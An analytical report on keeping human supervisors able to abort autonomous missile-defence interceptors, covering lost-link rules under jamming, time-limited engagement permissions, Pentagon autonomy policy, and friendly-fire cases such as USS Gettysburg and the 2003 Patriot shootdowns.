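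Suppose a second interceptor, also with an 80% chance, could still reach the target after the commander has had time to identify it. If the target is a cruise missile, aborting the first shot raises the chance that it gets through from 4% to 20%. That is a much smaller loss than giving up the only shot, so the threshold falls to about 2%. Firing early and keeping a second missile ready therefore justifies aborting on weaker evidence.

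The threshold rises sharply if the possible attacker carries a nuclear warhead. The American Physical Society notes that a single nuclear explosion over a major American city could kill a million people. Weighing a million deaths against 200, a commander with one shot would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the interception was a mistake before aborting it. This calculation counts only immediate deaths and leaves out the crisis that could start if the interceptor shot down another nuclear power's space rocket.

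### How test ranges stop a rocket

Missile test ranges offer an engineering comparison. A rocket under test may veer towards a town, so it often carries a flight termination system, which ends the flight on command by destroying the rocket or cutting its thrust. The current American rules are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which military ranges and NASA use.

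The system must be at least 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the same figure of flight safety systems for commercial launches. Proving that reliability by trial alone would take about 3,000 terminations in a row without a failure. No programme could afford that, so the council accepts a combination of design rules, component tests and pre-flight checks.

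Much of the design guards against missed aborts. The rocket normally carries duplicate termination circuits, each with its own power source, and engineers mount them apart so that the same damage doesn't disable both. The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times the power, over 95% of directions around the vehicle. Nobody can reverse termination once it has begun. To prevent false aborts, the receiver must accept a valid "arm" command before it accepts "terminate".

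The council also gives control of the termination system to range safety staff rather than to the organisation testing the rocket, which has an interest in completing the flight. That organisation may not activate the system without their approval. A drone with an autopilot generally needs a termination link independent of its ordinary control link. The independent link takes priority, and the ordinary one must not be able to override it.

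Combat interceptors would have trouble meeting all of these requirements because they have less room for duplicate parts. The council allows exceptions for tactical weapons and small vehicles. A range can also clear people from the area below and does not usually face an enemy jammer. The 99.9% figure is still a useful benchmark for how much engineering a dependable abort requires.

Some rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system, in which an onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. This removes the wait for a human and a radio link, so the delays in the 40-second example might fall from 22 seconds to one or two. It also makes the onboard software critical to safety. American guidance in the Federal Register (2025) covers the hardware of some termination systems but excludes this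 software, which an appendix to an earlier edition of the council's standard typically covers.

An interceptor could use the same method to destroy itself on leaving its permitted area. This would not protect an airliner mistaken for a target, because the interceptor can home on it without breaking any limit on its course. To detect the mistake, the onboard computer would need new information about what the aircraft is, which would usually have to come from outside the interceptor.

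### Thirty seconds in the boost phase

Intercepting an intercontinental missile in its boost phase leaves very little time before the interceptor has to launch. The American Physical Society modelled two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. It expects modern sensors to detect the Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch and to have enough data to fire an interceptor 20 seconds after that. For the Hwasong-18, an interceptor could be fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor would have to hit the Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of its launch and the Hwasong-18 within 145.

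Those firing times assume that nobody pauses to decide. The study defines decision time as any further time the defenders spend checking whether the launch is an intercontinental missile, another kind of missile or a deliberate deception, and whether their own system is working properly. Waiting shortens the distance an interceptor can cover, so a defence in orbit needs more interceptors to ensure that one is close enough.

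| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in quick succession | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates are optimistic. They assume that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that Alaska and the northern parts of the country are left undefended, which allows slightly later interception. Taking 30 seconds to decide requires fairly few extra interceptors against one liquid-fuelled missile but more than doubles the number needed against a solid-fuelled one.

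The study's prices imply roughly $20 million to $33 million per interceptor, so the extra 2,000 interceptors for a single Hwasong-18 would cost about $40 billion to $65 billion. Those prices rest on 2012 estimates, and according to the study, cheaper commercial launches could cut them by a factor of ten or more. More spending would not solve the problem for interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea, because a thirty-second delay would cut their reach against the Hwasong-18 by about 135 kilometres and leave them no safe place to wait.

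### Does Golden Dome need full autonomy?

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, argues that Golden Dome's command and control must make decisions without human input because of the timelines of hypersonic and massed missile attacks (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The boost-phase figures support her on one point, which is that if a human has to approve each shot, the country must either buy many more interceptors or accept that some missiles will be out of reach.

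The delay comes mainly from people. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece, describes a "massive" delay in signals between the ground and a satellite in geosynchronous orbit. That orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes only about a quarter of a second to get there and back, and space-based interceptors would be far lower. The piece is more persuasive about the time people need to study the threat and get approval. It recommends settling in advance which decisions a machine may make and recording each decision for later review, which could improve the rules for the next attack but could not reverse a shot.

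In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells artificial intelligence to the military, proposes a middle course. He describes moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and shrinking the fire-control crew from about a dozen to "two men in a can". Pentagon slides from the same week mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice.

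The American Physical Society's figures suggest that the network could fire at once and still let a supervisor decide during the flight whether to abort. In the study's model, an interceptor fired from orbit at a Hwasong-15 could fly for up to 220 seconds, and one fired at a Hwasong-18 for up to 120. With the 22 seconds of delays from the earlier example subtracted, the supervisor would have 198 and 98 seconds to stop a shot at maximum range if new evidence arrived. An abort may therefore be more practical than a veto here, even though these interceptors would be among the fastest weapons in the network. The interceptor would probably need a receiver anyway because, according to the study, it would steer partly on data from sensors elsewhere.

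The supervisor might learn in that time that the rocket was carrying a satellite, or that its course led nowhere near the United States. But an aborted interceptor does not return to orbit. It may have been the only one in range, and the study estimates that others would take about 200 seconds to orbit into position. By then a Hwasong-18, whose engines burn for about 170 seconds, would have finished its boost phase. An attacker could also launch cheap decoy rockets to make the network use up its interceptors. Other countries would also see interceptors leaving their host satellites before any human had approved the launch, which might alarm them because the interceptors could also destroy satellites.

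Porter's argument is weaker for the rest of Golden Dome. Midcourse defence allows minutes for a decision, although the last phase, when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts only about 30 seconds (Lamb, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal*). A single rule for the whole network would either rush some decisions unnecessarily or delay urgent ones. The Pentagon has also yet to decide whether to produce the boost-phase weapons, so they may never exist. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) opposes them, arguing that they would be expensive and that Russia and China could easily get around them. Without those weapons, the case for full autonomy would depend less on the speed of a single missile and more on the size of an attack.

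Large attacks are a serious problem for a human supervisor. If recognition and decision take 20 seconds per track, as in the earlier example, one person would need 33 minutes to review 100 incoming missiles, and an intercontinental missile from North Korea reaches Boston in about 40 minutes. Two people could do it in 17 minutes if they divided the tracks evenly. In a large attack, supervisors would do better to look for a mistake that affects many tracks, such as a rule that labels every launch from one area as hostile. They could then suspend the rule and abort the shots that depended on it with one order, if the network had recorded which shots those were.

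## What should an interceptor do when the link is jammed or lost?

An order to abort dozens of shots is useful only if the interceptors receive it. An enemy can prevent that by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the frequencies the controller uses. Links can also fail because a hill blocks the signal, a radio breaks, or a battery reaches the front before its communications equipment does. Designers and commanders therefore have to set a lost-link rule in advance, which specifies what a unit will do when it can no longer receive its controller's orders.

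A jammer often has the advantage of being closer to the interceptor than the controller is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an interceptor 20 kilometres from its controller and 5 kilometres from a jammer of equal power receives the noise 16 times more strongly than the order. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (Lourenço and Grilo, 2025) simulates a jammed swarm of four drones and assumes that signals fade faster than this, which would raise the figure to about 42. A jammer carried on the incoming aircraft therefore disrupts the link most late in the interceptor's flight, when an abort is already hardest.

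The simulated drones partly countered jamming with an antenna that receives almost nothing from one chosen direction. An interceptor with a jammer ahead of it and its controller behind it could use such an antenna to block much of the noise.

### Five possible rules

Under the most cautious rule, an interceptor aborts when it loses its link. An airliner that a battery has mistaken for a missile then survives even if the supervisor's abort order never gets through. But an attacker can stop every interceptor within range by switching on a jammer, which is probably much cheaper than building missiles that can evade interceptors.

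The opposite rule is to continue against the approved target. An attacker then can't stop the interceptor by jamming its link, but jamming still prevents operators from aborting the engagement. A Stinger always follows this rule because it has no link. The rule is harder to apply to a missile that needs updates from the ground, because without them its information about the target goes out of date. It may arrive where the target no longer is, and its seeker may pick out something else nearby. The rule for such a missile therefore needs to limit how far the object it finds can be from the approved target's predicted position.

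A drone can also circle until the link comes back or its fuel runs low. This works well if the fault is brief, but an enemy can defeat it by jamming until the attack has gone past. The drone may do better to fly away from the jammer while it waits, since doubling the distance cuts the jamming noise it receives to a quarter.

Returning to base saves the drone but helps the attacker about as much as an abort would. The drone must also find its way home without help. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (Sahu and Kumar, 2026) reports tests of a demanding version of this, in which a 1.8-kilogram drone took off from a larger hovering drone and tried to land on it again. It succeeded in 17 of 20 outdoor trials. The small drone steered partly by position data that the carrier sent by radio, and software predicted the carrier's movements when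 messages were late or missing. Such prediction can cover short gaps, but the trials also had working satellite positioning throughout, which a defender can't count on in a war.

A drone returning to a fixed spot on the ground needs less help, but a silent drone flying towards the base looks much like an attacker on the defenders' own radar. A return rule therefore needs a route or arrival time agreed with the batteries.

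Finally, a unit that loses its link could assume wider authority and choose targets normally reserved for the controller. Supporters of autonomous weapons often have this situation in mind. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It places human judgment mainly before deployment, when people authorise the use of force. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine gives different reasons why the military may need "completely autonomous systems": the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in artificial intelligence.

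Giving a unit wider authority to fire when it loses its link helps a defender who is under real attack and cut off. But an enemy could exploit that authority by jamming the unit while friendly aircraft are nearby, causing it to fire on them by mistake.

### A battery without its communications equipment

Human crews can lose their link too. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The Patriot crew could contact their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had the proper voice and data links.

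The Patriot system misidentified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew sent an electronic challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a failed power supply. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry believed that the battery's lack of voice and data links might have made those codes harder to obtain. It also thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

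Nobody jammed this battery, and a headquarters with a perfect link might still have failed to intervene within a minute. The missing equipment seems to have mattered mostly because the crew could not easily see what other units saw, yet still had the right to fire. This is a serious objection to giving a cut-off unit wider authority, because it would make more decisions with less information.

The Tornado's silence was also a kind of lost link, and under the battery's classification criteria it counted as a sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry thought these criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. A lost-link rule for a crewed battery could therefore narrow the criteria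 for firing, or require the crew to wait as long as they safely can. But if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waits could lose their radar and their lives.

### When continuing is worth the risk

Let q be the probability that the target is hostile, B the benefit of intercepting it if it is, and H the harm of hitting it if it is not. Continuing is better than aborting when

qB > (1 − q)H

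Equivalently, q must exceed H / (B + H). If a wrong interception does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, q must exceed 50/51, or about 0.98. In the earlier choice between an airliner and a cruise missile, H is 10 times B and the threshold is 0.91. With a possible nuclear attacker, the threshold falls to about 0.0002.

A single lost-link rule for a whole network would be a poor choice. An interceptor sent against a ballistic missile, which radars can recognise by its trajectory, should usually continue. One sent against something that could be an aircraft needs much stronger evidence to continue.

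The threshold for continuing can also be higher than the threshold for launching. Suppose H is 50 times B and a drone takes off when q is only 0.7, because a supervisor will study its camera picture before it attacks. If the link fails before the supervisor has looked, q is still 0.7, and the drone should return. If the link fails after the supervisor has confirmed the target, the drone should probably continue. The supervisor could send a "confirmed" message as soon as the picture is clear, so that the drone's computer has a record of the confirmation if the link then fails.

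Losing the link is also evidence about the target, and an enemy can change what that evidence means. In an invented example, a defence carries out 1,000 engagements, 950 against real attackers and 50 by mistake, and H is again 50 times B. Ordinary faults break the link in 10% of each group. That leaves 100 interceptors without a link, 95 of them chasing attackers, so q is 0.95 and they should abort. The defence gives up 95 interceptions but avoids 5 disasters, which together would do as much harm as 250 interceptions do good.

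Attackers then notice that interceptors abort when they lose contact, and start jamming during every attack. The link now fails in all 950 real engagements but still in only 5 of the mistaken ones, so q rises to 0.995. Aborting would forgo 950 interceptions to avoid the same 5 disasters, so the interceptors should continue. Once interceptors continue, though, attackers have less reason to pay for jammers. If they stop jamming, q returns to 0.95 and aborting is right again.

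Neither rule is best against an enemy who adapts. With these numbers, the two rules do equally well if the link fails in about 26% of real attacks. A defender could keep the rule secret or vary it between interceptors. Secrecy would probably not last long, because an enemy can jam a few interceptors and watch what they do.

If wide-area jamming cuts the link in all 1,000 engagements, including the 50 mistakes, losing the link gives no information about the target and q is 0.95. By the formula, the interceptors should then abort, even though all 950 attackers would get through. Commanders are unlikely to accept that, and it would be better to reduce the number of mistaken launches. If only 10 of the 1,000 engagements were mistakes, q would be 0.99 and the interceptors could continue.

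### Reaching fifty interceptors at once

Suppose a faulty identification rule has sent 50 interceptors after harmless objects. A supervisor discovers the error and broadcasts an abort order. Jamming destroys 60% of the packets, the small units in which digital radios send data. The order fits in one packet, and the controller repeats it.

If each repeat of the order independently has a 60% chance of being lost, the chance that an interceptor misses five in a row is 0.6^5, or about 0.08. Each interceptor therefore has a 0.92 chance of receiving the order, and the chance that all 50 receive it is 0.92^50, or less than 0.02. On average, about four interceptors miss the order and carry on.

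The controller needs to send the order 17 times for a 99% chance of reaching all 50 interceptors. At two transmissions per second, that takes eight seconds, a fifth of a 40-second flight. If the interceptors could acknowledge the order, the controller would know which of them had received it, but acknowledgements cross the same jammed airspace. If each direction loses 60% of its packets, an order and its acknowledgement both get through only 16% of the time.

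Real jamming makes these figures unreliable because losses are not independent: packets sent close together tend to be either all blocked or all received. Suppose a jammer repeatedly transmits for 60 seconds and then pauses for 40. It also blocks 60% of packets in the long run, but if the supervisor starts broadcasting at a random moment, there is a 52% chance that all 17 repeats fall within one period of jamming. The chance of reaching the interceptors drops from 99% to 48%, and sending the order more often within those eight seconds would hardly help.

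Link losses also tend to affect many interceptors at once. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, note that a failure in one member of a swarm of identical vehicles is likely to affect the others in the same way. Fifty interceptors with the same radio on the same frequency would be an example. Lourenço and Grilo warn that if interceptors relay messages to one another, a single broken link can end up cutting communication across the network. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

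It sometimes helps the supervisor when interceptors lose the same packets. If all 50 interceptors receive or miss each packet together, five repeats at well-separated times reach the whole group with probability 0.92, compared with less than 0.02 when every loss is independent. But in the other 8% of cases, all 50 miss the order. A second radio on a different frequency, or a relay in a different place, is therefore likely to help more than extra repeats on the first radio.

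### Permission that runs out

In all these cases, the supervisor has to get a message through to stop an interceptor. Time-limited permission removes that need. The interceptor may continue only for a set period, perhaps five seconds, unless the controller sends a renewal. To abort, the controller stops sending renewals. A jammer can no longer keep a mistaken engagement going, because blocking the renewals also causes an abort.

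A unit that receives nothing from its controller normally cannot tell whether the controller has no objection, has sent an objection that got lost, or has been destroyed. If its permission must be renewed regularly, the unit responds the same way in all three cases once the permission expires.

The drawback is false aborts, and their number depends on how long each permission lasts. The table uses the earlier 40-second flight, in which recognising a mistake, deciding to abort and carrying out the abort take 21 seconds, not counting transmission. The controller sends a renewal every half-second, and each renewal has an independent 60% chance of being lost to jamming. The last column assumes that no abort message arrives and that the interceptor received its final renewal just before the decision to abort.

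| Length of permission | Chance that a right engagement stops by accident | Latest useful evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | more than 99% | 17 seconds after launch |
| 5 seconds | 16% | 14 seconds after launch |
| 10 seconds | 0.1% | 9 seconds after launch |

A two-second permission is useless here because four lost renewals in a row end the engagement, and a run that long is almost certain in 40 seconds. With a five-second permission, about 8 of every 50 interceptors on correct targets would stop by accident. A ten-second permission almost eliminates these losses, but it leaves less than half of the 19 seconds in which new evidence can help when an abort order arrives at once. The controller would presumably send abort orders as well, so many interceptors would stop sooner than the table shows.

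The pattern of the jamming matters as much as the average share of renewals it blocks. A jammer that transmits for six seconds and pauses for four also blocks 60% of renewals, but it would stop nearly every interceptor whose permission lasts five seconds and none whose permission lasts ten. A commander setting the length therefore needs an estimate of how long the enemy can block the link without a break.

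The length of a permission also determines how early jamming must start to stop an interceptor. If an interceptor receives a ten-second renewal nine seconds before impact, cutting the link after that will not stop it. This protects the defence against a jammer on the target that works only at close range. But if the target is an airliner, withholding further renewals in those last nine seconds will not save it. A controller could issue longer permissions against ballistic missiles and shorter ones against objects that might be aircraft, by the same reasoning as the thresholds for q.

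If an interceptor's authorization to engage expires without renewal, a missile may have to destroy itself, while a drone could circle for a minute and then go home. Each renewal also needs authentication and a time stamp. Otherwise an enemy could record one and replay it to prolong a mistaken engagement after the controller has stopped sending them.

### Swarms that keep going without messages

Much research on interceptor swarms aims to make them depend less on the link. Kriuk and Kriuk (2025), in *Shepherd Grid Strategy*, simulated four interceptor drones pursuing one evasive target. The interceptors could fly at 50 metres per second and the target at 35, in a space two kilometres square and 500 metres high. The interceptors chased and followed the target, then formed a ring around it, 40 metres away. The nearest one attacked while the others kept the ring closed. A trial succeeded if an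 interceptor came within five metres of the target in 300 seconds or less.

Kriuk and Kriuk used a simulation to compare this method with conventional pursuit, in which several interceptors often head for the same point and leave gaps. They ran 100 trials per condition and varied the packet loss between interceptors from 0 to 80%.

| Packet loss | Success with the ring | Success with conventional pursuit |
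|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 85–90% | 45–50% |
| Up to 60% | above 80% | not stated |
| Above 60% | much lower | much lower |

With 100 trials per condition, chance could shift these percentages by up to about 10 points, which is too little to explain the gap at moderate loss. The paper claims an advantage of 20 to 25 points at every level of loss, but its own figures for 20–40% loss imply 35 to 45 points.

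It also claims to prove that the target cannot escape, but its numbers contradict this. The argument requires four circles of 25-metre radius, each centred on an interceptor, to cover the area around the target. The interceptors are 40 metres from the target, so none of the circles reaches it.

The swarm tolerates lost packets because each drone stores the planned formation, predicts the target's path, and can attack without waiting for the others to agree. In effect, its rule for a lost link is to continue the mission. The trials included no abort order and no mistaken target, so they do not show how well such a swarm would obey a supervisor. The paper also doesn't specify whether the simulated losses were independent or came in bursts, which matters a great deal for real jamming.

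The results are still somewhat concerning, because a swarm that completes more than 80% of its attacks at 60% packet loss would presumably complete mistaken attacks about as often. Designers could avoid this by combining the ring with time-limited permission, so that the drones could coordinate with one another from memory but could not attack once their permission expired.

A single drone presents the same trade-off. Lourenço and Grilo cite the war between Russia and Ukraine as having shown that drones are vulnerable to jamming, which cut communications and caused missions to fail. If image-recognition software guides an interceptor drone over the last stretch, jamming the pilot's video link at that stage no longer saves the target. But the pilot also can't break off the attack unless a separate command link still works. The handover to the software is therefore the pilot's last dependable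 chance to check what the drone is chasing.

### What American policy says about a lost link

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, used to restrict what semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could do when communications failed or deteriorated. Under the 2012 version, such a weapon was not allowed to select and attack new targets by itself. It could still abort, loiter, return or continue against its approved target.

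The clause did not cover supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets even when the link works, or crewed batteries such as Patriot. It would have covered an interceptor on a satellite only if a human had to select the target.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, has no such clause. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires an operator to select the targets or target groups, so a weapon that began choosing its own targets after losing contact would no longer qualify. For supervised autonomous weapons, readers have to piece together the policy on a lost link from several passages.

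One requirement is that a weapon stop or consult an operator when it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. A weapon without a link can't consult anyone, so it has to stop in that case, but it may continue as long as it stays within its limits. A commander who sets a short time limit is therefore giving something close to a time-limited permission, though without renewals.

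The directive also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it defines failure to include degraded communications and jamming. Together, these definitions seem to require that jamming alone not leave operators unable to stop the weapon in time. A designer might meet that requirement with a second link or a permission that expires. It is less clear whether a weapon that keeps operating when jammed could qualify, perhaps on the grounds that its narrow limits let it do little damage.

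The directive does not require every weapon to abort when in doubt. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

The interpretation matters because some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The exemption covers the local defence of staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapon targets equipment. It includes networked defences in which the weapon is far from the base it protects, and these probably depend most on a long-distance link. If jamming can prevent the supervisor from intervening, there is a good argument that the weapon is not operator-supervised in the directive's sense and needs the review.

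Officials must document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, but the directive does not require them to publish their reasons. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit waivers. Publishing at least the lost-link rule would let outsiders check whether a weapon's supervisor can still stop it when the link is jammed, though it would also help an enemy learn what jamming could achieve.

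## Why do supervisors who could stop a mistaken engagement fail to do so?

A supervisor with a working link to a unit may still not order it to stop. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea, and an officer who could have ordered the ship to stop gave no order for almost five minutes. The US Navy released a redacted report of its investigation a year later.

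### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for a group of warships led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. A different commander, aboard the carrier, directed the group's fighters. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, the group used "command by negation". This system applies the "proceed unless stopped" default to people, so subordinates act on their commander's intent unless a superior countermands them.

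The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. The Navy cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence command attending the rehearsal, and Shukla adds that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

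Gettysburg's equipment was also unreliable. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries aircraft by radio and displays the coded replies of friendly ones, had averaged eleven faults a day in the previous week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time without telling the carrier. Link 16, the data link that ships and jets use to share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Marine Corps Times. Meanwhile, the Houthis responded to the attack sooner than the Americans expected, and the carrier reassigned some of its strike jets to defend the ships.

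Shortly before 11.30 p.m. the last jets were returning to the carrier. A new shift was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew follow radar tracks and control the weapons. The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the group's airborne radar plane had radar trouble too. People on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They mistook two F/A-18F jets that appeared on their screens as "unknown" for anti-ship cruise missiles.

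About a minute after detecting the jets, Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging a track and fired an SM-2, a surface-to-air missile. Shukla describes the decision as self-defence. The crew of the first jet watched the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected and survived. About 40 seconds after the first launch, the ship fired at the second jet. It also targeted a third but did not fire.

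Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", without explaining who or what deactivated it. Marine Corps Times quotes the investigation, in which the jet's crew described feeling the aircraft shake as the missile passed and then seeing the missile explode in the water. They put the distance at one or two plane lengths, which fits The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet. According to Shukla, the pilot was manoeuvring hard and the missile's motor had burnt out five seconds earlier. The missile therefore almost certainly missed. None of these accounts mentions an abort command from the ship or explains why the warhead did not explode beside the jet.

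### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's staff had its first sign of trouble at 11.25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the display had shown as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the battle watch captain, apparently an officer on the group's staff, did not order Gettysburg to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, so other people may have tried to stop the firing.

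The watch captain probably could not have saved the first jet. The second crew saw the first missile explode before Gettysburg fired again, so that missile flew for less than about 40 seconds. With the 22 seconds of delays from the earlier examples, an abort would have worked only if the evidence had appeared in the first 18 seconds or so of flight. The second jet was easier to protect because its missile was still in the launcher for most of those 40 seconds, and a veto would have been enough. An order in the fifth minute was too late to help either crew.

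The public version of the investigation leaves out many of its conclusions, so any account of the watch captain's reasons is a guess. From the call "Stop shooting at us", the watch captain could learn that someone was firing at friendly forces, but not which ship was firing or at which track. The watch captain had to connect that call with Gettysburg's announcement, on a night when real missiles had been coming in for hours and a mistaken order to stop could have left a ship undefended. Silence was also a normal response under command by negation. If Gettysburg had needed permission, the watch captain would have had to look at the track before answering, but a ship waiting for an answer is in serious danger if the missile is real.

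People aboard the cruiser had a chance to stop the first shot as well. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up, and persist, when a superior seems about to make a mistake. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman’s Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025), they also blamed people "up and down" the chain of command for failing to voice concerns and for relying on technology over judgment.

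The standard definition of situational awareness is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. Gettysburg's crew perceived both jets on their screens but misunderstood what they saw. Once they had taken a landing jet for a missile, its course towards the ships looked like an attack. The carrier's approach controllers, who guide aircraft in to land, had information that would have corrected the mistake, because the first jet had already checked in with them.

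### When no reply means nothing

Gettysburg's crew, not its computers, concluded that the jets were hostile. They did so partly because they thought IFF and Link 16 were working and should have identified a friendly jet. The lack of a reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the equipment might not have been able to receive one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets. If the track doesn't reply, the chance that it is friendly falls from 50% to about 2%. If the IFF system is down half the time, the chance falls only to 34%. If the system is down now, the lack of a reply is no evidence, so the chance stays at 50%.

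An operator who knows about the IFF fault has a strong reason to call the carrier before firing. One who has just come on shift and hasn't heard about the fault sees the same screen and is nearly certain the contact is a missile. A display could help by showing, next to the word "unknown", when the IFF system last received a good reply from any aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Iraq war, the computers did misidentify aircraft. Patriots shot down the Tornado, which a battery had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, and in early April 2003 they shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18's pilot, Lt. Nathan White, was killed. Two PAC-3 interceptors, which destroy a target by hitting it, brought down his jet, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

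The magazine does not establish whether a person or the computer released those two interceptors. The difference matters to anyone giving orders to a battery, because automatic firing can change the effect of an order. Suppose a headquarters sees a doubtful track and tells a battery to make its launchers ready, intending to decide about firing a few seconds later. A battery that fires by hand will prepare and wait, but one in automatic mode may fire as soon as its launchers are ready, if nothing else was preventing a shot. A headquarters therefore needs to know a battery's mode before it sends even a precautionary order.

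Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that Patriot radars placed close together had picked up one another's signals, creating false targets that the software matched to real aircraft. He also thought the missiles' homing was faulty, because two of them had turned sharply to reach the jets. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had confirmed that the system performed as designed. Both could be partly right, since a design may allow occasional false targets and rely on the crew to catch them.

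After the war, the Army asked its Research Laboratory to explain why the crews had made these mistakes. Hawley (2007) describes the result in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%.

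The number of friendly flights helps explain the figure. According to SpaceNews, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights for every missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,600 for a missile, half of its missile alarms would have been false. Not every flight passed near a Patriot, but a system that identifies almost every aircraft correctly can still produce a large share of false alarms.

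### Why the crews believed the computer

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley writes that it causes people to monitor the system poorly and accept its recommendations without thinking. The general who requested the assessment had noticed both problems in Patriot crews, along with an "absolute trust in automation".

Patriot crews had learned to trust the system. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the machine. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional panel later concluded that Patriots had shot down at most four of 47 Scuds. Training consisted largely of drills that rewarded speed. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the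 key control posts.

Ordinary experience can make supervisors less likely to check a system's recommendations. If one in every 100 recommendations is wrong, a crew that follows all of them through 50 engagements has a 61% chance of never seeing an error, and each success seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary. The crew learns when to distrust the system only if trainers deliberately put mistakes into the exercises.

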